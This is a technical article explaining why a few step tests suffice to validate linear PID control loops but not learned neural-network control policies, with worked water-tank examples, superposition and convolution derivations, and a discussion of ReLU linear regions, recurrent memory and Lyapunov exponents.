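# Why a few step tests suffice for linear controllers but not for learned nonlinear policies

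## Control loops, step tests and learned policies

A control loop uses a sensor, a controller and an actuator to keep a physical quantity, such as the temperature of a room, near a chosen value. Engineers usually check a new loop with step tests, in which they suddenly change the chosen value, leave it changed, and record how the quantity moves. For the controllers most common in industry, a few step tests are normally enough to tell whether the loop is acceptable. A trained neural network can also be the controller, but good results in the same tests then support a much narrower conclusion.

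### A tank and its valve

In a simple example, a pump draws water from the bottom of a tank at whatever rate a downstream process needs. Water enters at the top through a valve, which the controller can set anywhere between closed (0%) and fully open (100%), and a sensor measures the level. The operator enters a setpoint, the value at which the controller has to hold the measured quantity, such as 1.0 metre. Many times a minute, the controller subtracts the measurement from the setpoint to get the error, then uses the error to compute its output, a new valve opening. If the level has fallen to 0.9 m, the error is 0.1 m and the valve opens further. As the level rises, the error shrinks and the valve moves back. Engineers call this a loop because the valve and the level affect each other.

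A disturbance is anything else that moves the level, such as a higher draw downstream or a pressure drop in the supply pipe. The controller needs no sensor for disturbances because they show up in the level, but it can correct for them only after the level has moved.

The valve also has a limit. Once it is fully open, a larger controller output does not increase the inflow. Until the output comes back into range, there is no working feedback, and the level depends only on the supply and the draw.

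Feedback can also do harm. Valves take time to move and levels to respond, so a controller that corrects too strongly will still be adding water when the level has passed the setpoint, and will then err in the other direction. Tuning means choosing how strongly and how fast the controller acts. EPRI's *Control System Tuning Assessment Guidelines* (2002), a guide for power plants, describes it as matching the size and speed of the control actions to the plant.

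### What a step test shows

In a step test, the engineer suddenly changes the setpoint or load, holds the change, and records the response. On the tank, the engineer might raise the setpoint from 1.0 to 1.2 m, or keep the setpoint and open a second drain. Parisini (2021), in lecture slides on industrial control, describes the step response of a stable system as its path from one equilibrium to another.

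Suppose the level climbs to 1.23 m, falls to 1.19 m and settles at 1.20 m. The overshoot is 0.03 m, or 15% of the 0.20 m change. *Step response specifications*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines percent overshoot as the peak minus the final value, divided by the final value. That works for a response that starts at zero. The tank calculation needs both values measured from the starting level, because otherwise the formula gives 2.5%, which is too low.

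The settling time is how long the response takes to enter a band around the final value and stay there. In the textbook, the band can be 5% or 2%, which on this step is 1 cm or 4 mm either way, so a settling time means little without its band. The engineer also looks at the oscillation. Peaks that shrink quickly are harmless in most plants, but peaks that shrink slowly are a sign that the loop is close to instability. If the peaks grow, the engineer stops the test.

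The same test can also be used for tuning. In the procedure in *MIL-HDBK-1003/3*, a US military handbook that covers heating and ventilation controls, the technician makes step changes in the setpoint and adjusts a controller setting until control is stable.

The person who accepts a controller, unlike the person who tunes it, has to infer from the tests how it will behave in operating conditions nobody tried. A test of a level controller might move the level from 1.0 to 1.2 m, but the buyer wants to know what the controller will do at 2.5 m, or when the supply pressure drops during a large setpoint change. How far the test results can be extrapolated depends on the test record and on what else the engineer knows about the controller and the plant.

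### PID controllers

Most controllers in industry compute their output with one short formula. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds three terms:

output = Kp × (error) + Ki × (error accumulated over time) + Kd × (rate of change of the error)

The engineer chooses the gains Kp, Ki and Kd during tuning, and they stay fixed afterwards. The standard textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper-making, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) still describes PID as dominant at this level of a plant. Many of these controllers leave out the derivative term, which amplifies measurement noise. Åström and Murray report that 94.4% of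 the controllers on more than a hundred boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, used only the proportional and integral terms.

The proportional term responds to the current error, and alone it usually leaves an offset. In Åström and Murray's simulation of a process with three equal lags in series, the output settles 50%, 33% and 17% below the setpoint when the gain Kp is 1, 2 and 5. Raising the gain reduces the offset but makes the loop more oscillatory, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable.

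The integral term removes the offset. If the output and the error have both come to rest, the accumulated error must have stopped growing, which can happen only if the error is zero. So if the loop reaches a steady state, it does so at the setpoint. Åström and Murray point out that this argument does not assume a linear plant. It depends on the controller's formula, so anyone can check it by reading the formula, without running a test.

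The derivative term extrapolates the error a short way ahead and so damps the oscillation.

For the tank, suppose Kp is 50 percentage points of valve opening per metre of error, and the valve is 60% open while the level is steady. Raising the setpoint by 0.2 m immediately moves the valve to 70%, and raising it by 0.4 m moves it to 80%, whether the level started at 1 m or 2 m. This proportionality is one of the two properties that make up superposition. It fails for a 1 m increase, because the formula gives 110% and the valve can't open past 100%.

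### Learned policies

A learned policy is a controller whose rule for turning measurements into actions comes from training. In reinforcement learning, "policy" usually means a map from the state of a process to a control action. The map is most often a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights.

Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023), in *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning*, trained such a network to hold the level of a laboratory tank. A pump fills the upper of two tanks, which drains through a hole into the lower one, which drains through another hole into a container. The network receives both levels, the setpoint and the accumulated error, and returns a voltage for the pump. *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023), by the same researchers, gives the voltage range as 0 to 10 V, so the pump has a limit, like a valve.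 Zhang and colleagues stress that an ordinary PID controller could do this job. They chose the tank because a training method that fails on an easy plant is unlikely to succeed on a hard one.

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The most common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs zero when its input is negative and the input itself otherwise. In a network of ReLU units, all the nonlinearity comes from this switch at zero. A modest network with four inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output has 4,545 weights and constants, whereas a PID controller has three gains. An engineer can look at the three gains and judge roughly how the controller will behave, but nobody can do that with 4,545 weights and constants.

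Reinforcement learning finds the weights by trial and error. At each time step, the current policy outputs an action with some random variation added, the process or a simulation of it moves to its next state, and a reward function scores the outcome. Zhang and colleagues used the negative square of the distance between level and setpoint as the reward. After each batch of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to higher total reward more likely. Their training runs took 400,000 steps, each representing two seconds of tank operation. On the real rig, that would have been more than nine days of continuous pumping, much of it under a bad controller, which is why nearly everyone trains in a simulator first. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, Aramco and Yokogawa also did this before commissioning learned controllers at a Saudi gas plant.

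Training can build on another controller. *Integrating process design and control using reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a preliminary stage where the network can imitate an existing controller. Zhang and colleagues add the network's output to that of a rough proportional controller, so that early actions at least move the level in the right direction.

The standard objective is the total cost or reward averaged over the conditions sampled in training. A state that seldom comes up in training has little influence on the weights. A good average does not guarantee stability or reaching the setpoint without an offset, and Bloor and colleagues note that standard formulations of reinforcement learning do not by themselves guarantee either.

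Zhang and colleagues gave their tank-control network the accumulated error as an input so that it could use it as a PID controller uses its integral term. When they trained the network on one fixed simulated tank, it did not use this input. It adjusted its gains to each setpoint in a way that suited that particular tank, and they expect reinforcement learning on a single model to typically have the same result. Such a policy can track perfectly in its own simulator, so step tests run there will not reveal the fault, but an offset appears when the real tank differs from the model. They then trained on many simulated tanks with randomly chosen properties, and the resulting policies reached their setpoints on the real rig, even after the experimenters opened an extra outlet. The PID formula guarantees that no lasting offset remains, but for the learned policies this had to be established by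 experiment.

Two training runs with identical settings can also produce different controllers, because the weights start at random values. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports training 50 policies with each of three algorithms on a simulated industrial process. With two of the algorithms, some runs succeeded and the others got stuck on a poor policy. One failed policy drove the output to 100 when the setpoint was 70, an error that a single step test would reveal. All the researchers work for a company that sells AI for manufacturing, and the study was done only in simulation, so the proportions may not carry over to other plants. A test result applies only to the set of weights tested, so a retrained policy counts as a new controller.

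### Operating points and local gain

An operating point is a steady condition of the plant and controller, defined by the values of everything the controller reads. On the first tank, a steady level of 1.0 m is a different operating point under a heavy draw than under a light one, because the valve must be further open and a different accumulated error holds it there. A policy that also reads the water temperature has a separate set of operating points for each temperature.

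A controller's local gain at a given state is how much its output changes for a small change in an input, or the derivative of the output with respect to that input. If the level of the first tank drops by a centimetre, the proportional term of its PID controller opens the valve by half a percentage point, whatever the level and draw, as long as the valve is within its limits. A learned policy has a local gain for each input, and each gain can change from state to state.

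Plants also have local gains that vary. In a tank that drains through a hole, water flows out at a rate proportional to the square root of the depth above the hole, so a small increase in inflow raises the final level twice as far at a depth of 80 cm as at 20 cm. A PID loop on such a tank is only approximately linear. Engineers accept this because they can predict from the square-root law how the gain will vary and that it will vary smoothly, whereas no such law governs a set of trained weights.

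One ReLU unit can change a controller's behaviour outside the tested range without changing the step-test results. Two level controllers could be identical except that the second has an extra unit whose weighted sum is negative below 1.5 m and positive above it. Below 1.5 m the unit contributes exactly zero, so every step test between 1.0 and 1.2 m produces the same record for both controllers. Above 1.5 m the second controller has a different local gain, which may improve control or may be high enough to make the loop oscillate. An engineer who has only those test records cannot tell which controller is on the tank.

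A handful of step tests may well be enough to infer the rest of a linear controller's behavior. For a learned nonlinear policy, whether a handful is enough depends on where the tests lie and what else the engineer knows about the policy's weights.

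## What a few step tests establish in a linear loop

A linear loop is a controller and plant that together obey superposition and do not change with time. An engineer who has recorded such a loop's response to one setpoint step can calculate its response to any other sequence of setpoint changes.

### Scaling, additivity and time invariance

Superposition combines two properties, scaling and additivity. Scaling means that multiplying an input by a number multiplies the response by the same number. If a setpoint step of 10 cm overshoots by 1 cm, a step of 30 cm overshoots by 3 cm, and a step of −10 cm produces the mirror image of the 10 cm response. Additivity means that the response to two simultaneous inputs is the sum of the responses to each alone. If the operator raises the setpoint as someone opens a drain, the level follows the sum of two curves that an engineer could have recorded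 in separate tests.

Time invariance means that delaying an input delays the response by the same amount and changes nothing else. Without it, a test made in March might not predict the response in April. A loop can obey superposition without being time-invariant. For example, a heat exchanger that slowly fouls may respond in proportion to its input on any given day, but less strongly each month.

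These properties usually apply to deviations from an operating point, not to the raw readings. Sala Piqueras (2023), in *Intuitive understanding of superposition and time invariance of linear dynamic systems*, simulates a system that rests at an output of 4 when its input is 2. Doubling the input to 4 takes the output to 7, not 8, because the system's equation contains a constant. The change in the settled output, however, is always 1.5 times the change in input. A single test, in which an input step of 0.5 raises the output by 0.75, is enough to find that ratio. He uses it to calculate that an input step of 0.83 will take the output from 4 to 5.25.

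### From one step to every input

A digital controller samples its sensor at fixed intervals, so the history of the setpoint is a list of numbers r(0), r(1), r(2) and so on, measured from the operating point. If the loop is at rest before sample 0, its response to the whole list can be calculated from one step test.

1. Let Δr(j) = r(j) − r(j−1) be the change of setpoint at sample j. The setpoint at any moment is the sum of all the changes so far, so the whole history is a stack of steps, each of which starts at its own sample and then stays on.
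2. Let S(k) be the response of the level k samples after a setpoint step of size 1. The test itself can use a step of any convenient size, because scaling allows the engineer to divide the record by that size.
3. By time invariance, a step of size 1 made at sample j contributes S(k−j) at sample k. By scaling, a step of size Δr(j) contributes Δr(j) × S(k−j).
4. By additivity, the level at sample k is the sum of these contributions:

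y(k) = Δr(0) × S(k) + Δr(1) × S(k−1) + … + Δr(k) × S(0)

Here y(k) is the level's deviation from the operating point. The sum, called a convolution, stops at Δr(k) because later changes cannot affect the present level. The operator chooses the values of Δr, and the values of S come from the test record, so no further measurements are needed. For a setpoint that moves smoothly, the sum becomes an integral as the steps shrink.

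Plants have relied on this formula for decades. Model predictive control, a method that repeatedly calculates the best next moves from a forecast of the plant, often uses it with valve openings or other plant inputs in place of the setpoint. In *Model Predictive Control*, Seborg and colleagues (2011) typically keep 30 to 120 values of S, because all later values are the same once the response has settled. In one of their examples, the output starts to move three minutes after the input and eventually rises by 5 for each unit of input. With one sample a minute, the first three values are zero, the fourth is 0.32 and the eightieth is 4.97. They do not use this form of the model for unstable plants, because it requires the response to settle. Qin and Badgwell (2003) surveyed vendors of these controllers and counted about 4,500 linear applications in 1999, nearly 2,000 of them in oil refining.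 This is good evidence that real plants often behave linearly enough for the formula to be useful.

Superposition lets an engineer calculate a linear loop's response to combined inputs from its responses to the individual ones, but the engineer still has to check the result against the design limits. Suppose the error must never exceed 5 cm. Two 4 cm setpoint steps both pass when made well apart, but produce an 8 cm error when made together. Textbooks sometimes claim slightly more than superposition guarantees. In *Standard Time Inputs*, Zywno proposes a few standard inputs as building blocks, because nobody can test infinitely many, and concludes that if the response to each block is adequate, the overall response will be adequate too.

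### A tank worked by hand

In a simple example, a tank's level is measured in centimetres from its starting value, and u is the inflow above what balances the draw, so the level rises by u centimetres at each sample. The controller sets u to 0.5 times the error. If the error is 4 cm, the level rises by 2 cm and the error falls to 2 cm. At the next sample, the level rises by 1 cm and the error falls to 1 cm. The error halves at every sample as long as the setpoint doesn't change.

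A setpoint step of size 1 therefore produces errors of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The formula for the level also gives the error when these numbers replace S.

Suppose the operator raises the setpoint by 4 cm at sample 0 and lowers it by 2 cm at sample 3. At sample 3, the +4 cm step contributes an error of 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 cm and the −2 cm step, which has just happened, contributes −2 cm, so the predicted error is −1.5 cm. One sample later both contributions have halved, to 0.25 cm and −1 cm, and the predicted error is −0.75 cm.

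We can check this by computing the tank's level directly, without superposition. The level rises from 0 to 2, 3 and then 3.5 cm. At sample 3 the setpoint drops to 2 cm, so the error is 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 cm. The controller sets u to −0.75, which lowers the level to 2.75 cm and leaves an error of −0.75 cm.

| Sample | Setpoint (cm) | Error from +4 step | Error from −2 step | Predicted error | Level, followed directly | Error, followed directly |
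|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | −2 | −1.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.75 | 2.75 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.125 | −0.5 | −0.375 | 2.375 | −0.375 |

The same record also predicts responses to setpoint changes other than a single step. If the operator raises the setpoint by 1 cm at every sample, the contributions to the gap are 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, so the level ends up trailing the setpoint by 2 cm.

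A single step test also shows how far the level can move under any sequence of setpoint changes. After a unit setpoint step, the level is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 cm at successive samples, so it rises by 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and so on, and these rises add up to 1. In any linear loop, the sum of the sizes of these increments, multiplied by the largest setpoint deviation, is the furthest the level can move from the operating point. In this example, if the setpoint stays within 10 cm of the operating point, the level does too.

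### One test for each input

The draw on the tank is also an input. If it rises by 1 cm per sample and holds at the new rate, the error goes through 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 cm and approaches 2 cm. It settles there because the controller supplies the extra 1 cm per sample only when the error is 2 cm. A setpoint step doesn't show this offset, because the error shrinks to zero after one.

A linear loop therefore needs one step test for the setpoint and one for each place where a disturbance enters. A leak and an extra draw both take water out of the tank, so one test covers both. The engineer can record every sensor during the same test. Combinations of changes need no extra tests either, because their effects add. Suppose the setpoint rises by 4 cm at sample 0 and the draw increases by 0.5 cm per sample at sample 2. At sample 4, the setpoint step contributes an error of 0.25 cm and the draw contributes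 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 cm, so the error is 1 cm.

An engineer who knows the controller's formula sometimes needs fewer tests. In this tank, dividing the level's response to a setpoint step by the controller gain of 0.5 gives the size of the level's response to an extra draw. Tuning engineers use the formula similarly when they test the plant by itself. *Implement an Effective Loop Tuning Strategy* (2013), an article by two Emerson engineers in the magazine CEP, describes a procedure in which the engineer switches the controller to manual, steps its output by a small percentage, and calculates the controller settings from the response.

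In practice engineers make more than one test per input. The CEP article bases the settings on an average of several step tests around the normal operating range. Control Station's *How to Perform a Step Test* (2016), a guide from a company that runs workshops on PID tuning, recommends three "doublets". In a doublet the setpoint goes up, then down past its starting value, then back, so the guide counts nine step tests. For controllers that handle many variables at once, Watanabe's *Engineering Technique For Successful Advanced Control Of Plants Using Multi-Variable Controller*, a report from the vendor Yokogawa, asks for at least five steps of each input, one input at a time. These numbers give a fair idea of what engineers mean by a few tests, but they are for fitting a model or tuning a controller, and someone who only has to accept a finished loop may need fewer.

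In a linear loop, the main reason to repeat a test is noise. Scaling a recorded response to predict a larger step also scales its errors, so an uncertainty of 0.2 cm in a 4 cm step test becomes 2 cm in the prediction for a 40 cm step. Averaging four tests halves the random error, and averaging nine cuts it to a third. A larger test step also helps. Control Station advises a setpoint step at least four times the noise band. McMillan and Weiner's column *Model Predictive Control* gives a rule of thumb of five times the noise band for the response. In *MPC*, Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou aim for a signal at least six times the noise.

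Watanabe recommends steps of different lengths, because a step that lasts longer than the response is best for finding the final gain, while shorter steps are best for finding the delay and the speed. Repeating the test in both directions and at several step sizes can also reveal that a loop is not linear.

### Stability from every starting state

A step test starts from rest, but a loop in service may start from any state, such as a nearly empty tank after a pump failure. The starting state doesn't affect the stability of a linear loop. In the example, the error halves at every sample whether it begins at 1 cm or 1,000 cm, so the loop always returns to its operating point.

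With a proportional-integral controller, the state has two parts, the level and the accumulated error. Suppose the loop returns to its operating point when it starts with the level 1 cm too low and no accumulated error, and also when it starts at the right level with one unit of accumulated error. By scaling, it returns from any multiple of either start, and by additivity, it returns from any sum of those multiples, which covers every possible state. The region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the loop returns to a given operating point, therefore contains every state. For a loop with ten stored quantities, the same argument needs ten starting states.

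Scaling also means a linear loop stable for small disturbances is stable for large ones. If an oscillation of 1 cm dies away, an oscillation of 50 cm dies away at the same rate.

### What step tests can still miss

A mode is a pattern of motion that a linear loop can follow by itself, such as the tank's halving error. A step test reveals a mode only if the input sets that mode in motion and the recorded measurement shows it.

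Suppose the valve splits its flow equally between two identical tanks, and the sensor reads their average level. Moving the valve can't make one tank fuller than the other, so a setpoint test never produces a difference between them. If a user then draws water from only one tank, that tank can run dry while the other overflows, even though the average stays at the setpoint. A second level sensor would reveal the problem, but only in a test that draws water from only one tank.

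A controller can also hide a mode of the plant from a setpoint test. For example, a reactor's temperature may run away if left alone, and the controller's formula may exactly cancel that runaway pattern in the response to the setpoint. A setpoint step from rest then shows no sign of the runaway, but the smallest change in heat load starts one that the controller does not stop. This is another reason to run a load test as well as a setpoint test.

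An engineer may miss a slow mode by stopping the recording too early. For plants that settle by themselves, McMillan and Weiner describe holding each step until the response has covered 98% of its final change. Even a step held that long cannot reveal a drift smaller than the noise. Engineers usually deal with hidden modes by examining the plant as well as the records. A piping drawing shows the two tanks, and the controller's formula shows which modes it might cancel.

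### No real plant is linear

All of this assumes a linear loop, but no real plant is linear over its whole range. Valves stick, they can't move past fully open or fully closed, and the effect of a valve movement depends on how far open the valve already is. Step tests on a PID loop are therefore arguably local evidence too, valid only for the operating point, step sizes and directions tried.

The objection is well supported. Qin and Badgwell describe the usual linear models as approximations around an operating point, and warn that models fitted only to test data cannot generally predict behaviour beyond the range of the tests. Scaling fails for small steps because valves stick. According to the CEP article, it is not uncommon for a valve to stay still until the controller output has changed by more than 2%. The response to a step down can also fail to mirror the response to a step up, sometimes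 dangerously. In a hydrocracker, a refinery reactor cooled with hydrogen, reducing the hydrogen flow can cause the temperature to run away, so the article recommends testing by increasing the flow and then returning it to its normal rate.

Scaling fails for large steps too. Suppose the valve on the example tank can add at most 1 cm per sample. A setpoint step of 2 cm requires exactly 1 cm in the first sample, so the test looks linear, with errors of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 cm. Doubling these errors predicts 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 cm for a 4 cm step. The real errors are 4, 3, 2 and 1 cm, because the valve had already reached its limit in the 2 cm test.

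A valve's gain can change even between moderate openings. The CEP article compares two common types, a globe valve and a butterfly valve. At about 38% open, a 1% change in controller output changes the flow by 1% with either valve. At about 50% open, the same change alters the flow by 1.5% with the globe valve and 0.5% with the butterfly valve. The article uses this change in gain to explain why a loop can become unstable when a plant temporarily runs at reduced output.

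Passing a few step tests does not prove that a PID loop will behave well under all conditions, but the controller adds no unknown nonlinearity. Its gains are fixed, so within its output limits any change in the loop's behaviour must come from the plant, and the engineer often knows why and how the plant changes.

For the example tank, this knowledge lets the engineer calculate how the loop behaves between the tested openings from the valve's curve and one number in the controller. Suppose the engineer tested the loop at a valve gain of 1. If the gain at another opening is g, each sample multiplies a small error by 1 − 0.5g. With the globe valve at 50% open the factor is 0.25, and with the butterfly valve it is 0.75, so the loop responds faster or slower than in the test but remains stable. The CEP article recommends keeping the valve gain between 0.5 and 2. Over that range the factor lies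 between 0.75 and 0, so the error never changes sign. The loop would become unstable only at a gain above 4.

Engineers can predict valve saturation just as easily, because they can calculate from the controller's formula how much flow each step will require. During operation, they can see the controller output stay at its limit.

Engineers can also remove some of the nonlinearity. They repair sticking valves and then repeat the tests. Darby and colleagues explain that if engineers know a valve's curve, they can add its inverse to the control software, so that the rest of the controller works with a nearly linear response. They can also put a fast flow controller around the valve and have the slower controller adjust the flow setpoint, which makes the plant's response to the slower controller more linear. McMillan's *Tuning and Control Loop Performance* (2015) has a chapter on nonlinearities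 and covers gain scheduling, in which the controller switches between gains chosen for different conditions.

These remedies all require knowledge of the plant, and that knowledge can be poor or out of date. The pH of a liquid can respond hundreds of times more strongly to a little acid near neutral than far from it, and this response changes with the liquid's composition. A plant may also change after the tests, and Darby and colleagues recommend testing again when a rebuild makes control worse. In such cases even a PID loop needs tests at several operating points. In an interview with McMillan and Weiner, Darby advises engineers who build plant models to test near the expected limits of operation as well as at the normal operating point.

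## Why a neural policy responds differently at different operating points

A neural policy adds its own variation in gain to the plant's. In a network of ReLU units this variation has an exact form.

### Linear regions

A ReLU unit is on when it passes its weighted sum through and off when it outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is a straight-line function of its inputs plus a constant:

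u = Wᵢ x + bᵢ

Here x is the list of everything the controller reads, u is its output, and i is the number of the linear region, the part of the input space in which one pattern of on and off units applies. Wᵢ contains the local gains, one for each input, and bᵢ is the constant. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the gains by multiplying the network's weight matrices together, after setting to zero the columns that belong to units that are off. For a network with L hidden layers:

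Wᵢ = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ D⁽ᴸ⁾ W⁽ᴸ⁾ … D⁽¹⁾ W⁽¹⁾

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. When an input crosses the border between two regions, at least one of these entries flips. The gain can therefore jump at the border, even though the output stays continuous.

A small hypothetical policy for the tank loop shows the effect. The level and setpoint are now percentages of the tank's height, and the level again rises by u at each sample.

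u = 0.5e + 2·max(0, e − m) − 2·max(0, −e − m), with m = 4 − r/20

Here e is the error, r is the setpoint, and the valve limits u to between −10 and +10. The policy corrects small errors with a gain of 0.5 and reacts more strongly to errors larger than m. Training that rewards fast recovery from large errors could plausibly produce a similar policy. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) proves that a finite ReLU network can represent any continuous policy made of finitely many straight-line pieces.

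This policy needs only four units: the two in the formula, and two more that together make up the term 0.5e.

| Where | Output before the valve's limits | Gain on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Error within ±m, setpoint below 80% | 0.5e | 0.5 |
| Error above the band | 2.5e + 0.1r − 8 | 2.5 |
| Error below the band | 2.5e − 0.1r + 8 | 2.5 |
| Error near zero, setpoint above 80% | 4.5e | 4.5 |

At a setpoint of 20%, the low-gain band, ±m, extends 3 points either side of zero error. It narrows as the setpoint rises and disappears at 80%. Above 80%, both extra units are on at zero error, which gives the gain of 4.5.

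### One policy at four setpoints

In this loop the new error is the old error minus u, so a gain of g multiplies a small error by 1 − g at each sample. A gain of 0.5 halves the error. A gain of 2.5 multiplies it by −1.5, so the error changes sign and grows by half.

A 1-point setpoint step ending at 20%, 40% or 60% stays inside the low-gain band, and the three records are identical. From these records, superposition would predict the error sequence 5, 2.5, 1.25 for a 5-point step at any of these setpoints, but the policy produces a different sequence at each one.

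| Setpoint after the step | m | Errors after a 1-point step | Errors after a 5-point step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 5, −1.5, −0.75 |
| 40% | 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 5, −3.5, 1.25, 0.625 |
| 60% | 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 5, −5, 5, −5 and so on |
| 80% | 0 | 1, −1.5, 2.25 | 5, −5, 5, −5 and so on |

At 40%, the error of 5 exceeds the band by 3, so the output is 2.5 + 6 = 8.5 and the level overshoots by 3.5 points. The next output is −1.75 − 3 = −4.75, which leaves an error of 1.25. This error is inside the band, so it halves at every later sample.

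At 60%, the same step calls for an output of 10.5, but the valve delivers only 10. The error becomes −5, and the next sample repeats this with the signs reversed. The loop has entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation of fixed size. A 5-point step causes this at every setpoint from 55% upwards.

At 80% the low-gain band is gone, and even a step of 0.1 points produces a growing oscillation, with successive errors of 0.1, −0.15 and 0.225. The oscillation grows until the valve reaches its limits, and the level then keeps swinging over a range of 10 points.

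### Why a linear plant does not help

The tank in this example is linear as long as the valve stays within its limits, so the policy alone causes superposition to fail at 20% and 40%.

Suppose two disturbances, acting separately, each produce a history of errors and valve movements. Additivity requires that the sum of the two histories also satisfy the loop's equations. The sum satisfies the tank's equation because the level adds up the inflows. It satisfies the controller's equation only if the controller's output for the summed error equals the sum of its two separate outputs. At a setpoint of 40%, the controller outputs 1 for an error of 2, but 6 for an error of 4, where additivity requires 2.

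Inside one region, the loop is exactly linear in deviations from its operating point. Everything step tests establish for a linear loop therefore applies, as long as the combined motion and each motion that makes it up stay in that region. The three identical 1-point records are an example, but they don't show the gain on the other side of the border, and the border moves with the setpoint.

The constant bᵢ also helps determine where the loop settles. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (2021) points out that a loop's equilibrium under a given feedback policy generally differs from the target. If training had left an extra 0.1 in the example policy's output, the level would settle 0.2 points above the setpoint wherever the gain is 0.5. A region with a different gain or constant would have a different offset.

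### Smooth networks

Many policies replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The gain formula still works if we replace the zeros and ones in each D with the slope of each unit's curve at its current input. The gain then changes continuously, and the network is not exactly linear in any region. For example, the one-unit policy u = 10·tanh(e/20) has a gain of 0.5 at zero error and 0.21 at an error of 20 points.

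Smoothness makes local analysis easier. *Neural network optimal feedback control* describes how an engineer can find an equilibrium numerically, calculate the exact derivatives of the closed loop there, and apply the stability test for linear systems. The result holds for small disturbances around that equilibrium, and the calculation must be repeated for any other equilibrium.

A smooth gain can still change very quickly, because a steep tanh is almost a switch. One of the policies that Gu and colleagues trained on their simulated process learned "bang-bang" control, in which the output jumps between extremes. The local gain of such a controller is very large where its output jumps and almost zero elsewhere. Under this policy, the process overshot and oscillated without settling, while a policy from a different training algorithm brought the same process smoothly to its setpoint.

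Engineers often use a network because its gain can vary. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) treats the gain that stabilises a walking robot as a quantity that changes with the robot's state and with time. In *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026), a policy equivalent to a ReLU network with one hidden layer swings a pendulum up from near its hanging position and balances it upright by applying different affine feedback laws in different parts of the state space. Conventional gain scheduling works similarly, except that an engineer chose the schedule and can read it.

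### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy keeps a set of internal numbers, its hidden state, and updates them at every sample. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, write this as two equations:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t)) and a(t) = π(o(t), h(t))

In a recurrent policy, the hidden state can switch units on or off and so change the gain on the error. The same level and setpoint can then produce different valve movements, depending on what happened earlier. A PID controller also has memory, in its accumulated error, but that memory only adds to the output and doesn't change the gains.

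The hidden state can settle at more than one value under the same steady readings. For example, suppose a single memory unit has the update h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + o(t)). If o stays at zero, h settles near +0.96 or −0.96, depending on its past. A loop with such a unit can have two operating points with the same level, setpoint and draw, but respond differently to the same step at each. An engineer who waits only for the level to settle before a test may not know which operating point the test started from.

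Trained recurrent policies may be more stable than this suggests. Li and colleagues trained recurrent policies on mazes and simple video games, using two training methods and three network designs. They ran pairs of copies from almost identical states and measured the gap between them. The gap tended to shrink for trained policies but grew for networks with random weights. When they disturbed the environment or the hidden state, the trained policy soon returned to its usual repeating cycle.

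This is good evidence that training can make memory stable, but the experimental setting favoured stability. The environment restarted after every episode, and the researchers attribute the cycles partly to those restarts, whereas a tank in service never restarts. The researchers also disturbed policies that had already settled into a task, so the results are weak evidence of how a policy would respond to a large change of setpoint.

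### How many regions a policy crosses

Cohan and colleagues studied how linear regions develop during training. They used four simulated locomotion tasks (HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer) and 18 network configurations with 32 to 192 ReLU units in one to four hidden layers. They trained each configuration five times on each task, for two million time steps, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

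To identify a region, they recorded a 1 for each unit that was on and a 0 for each that was off. They then joined successive states on a robot's path with straight lines and calculated where each unit switched along them, which also caught regions the robot skipped between samples. They divided the number of crossings by the number of units and the length of the path to get a region density.

Training did not strongly concentrate regions along the paths a robot uses most, where closer packing could allow finer control. Along a fixed path recorded from the finished policy, the density of regions rose by only about 50% during training, and paths made by random actions had densities in the same range. Along the path that the policy was following at each stage of training, the density fell, because the paths grew longer faster than the number of crossings increased.

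The number of regions seems to depend on how a policy was trained as well as on what it does. When Cohan and colleagues trained new networks to imitate finished HalfCheetah policies, aiming for similar rewards, the new networks had much lower region densities and did not show the general rise during training. Cohan and colleagues suggest that the different training history or the different starting weights may explain this.

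Most of these tasks involve cyclic movement, although a simulated lunar lander showed a similar gradual rise. It is also unclear how well the numbers apply to a process controller with a few inputs.

### Whether small differences grow

Region counts describe the policy by itself, whereas an engineer cares about the loop. One way to examine the loop is to start it twice from almost the same state and see whether the two runs converge. *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* (2026) gives the formula for how a small difference in state develops. At every step, the loop multiplies the difference by

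(effect of the state on the next state) + (effect of the action on the next state) × (local gain of the policy)

For the tank, the factor is 1 − g, because a higher level reduces the error and with it the inflow. With several states the factors are matrices, and their product along the path gives the total growth. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the average growth rate on a logarithmic scale:

λ = (1/t) × ln(difference after t steps / initial difference)

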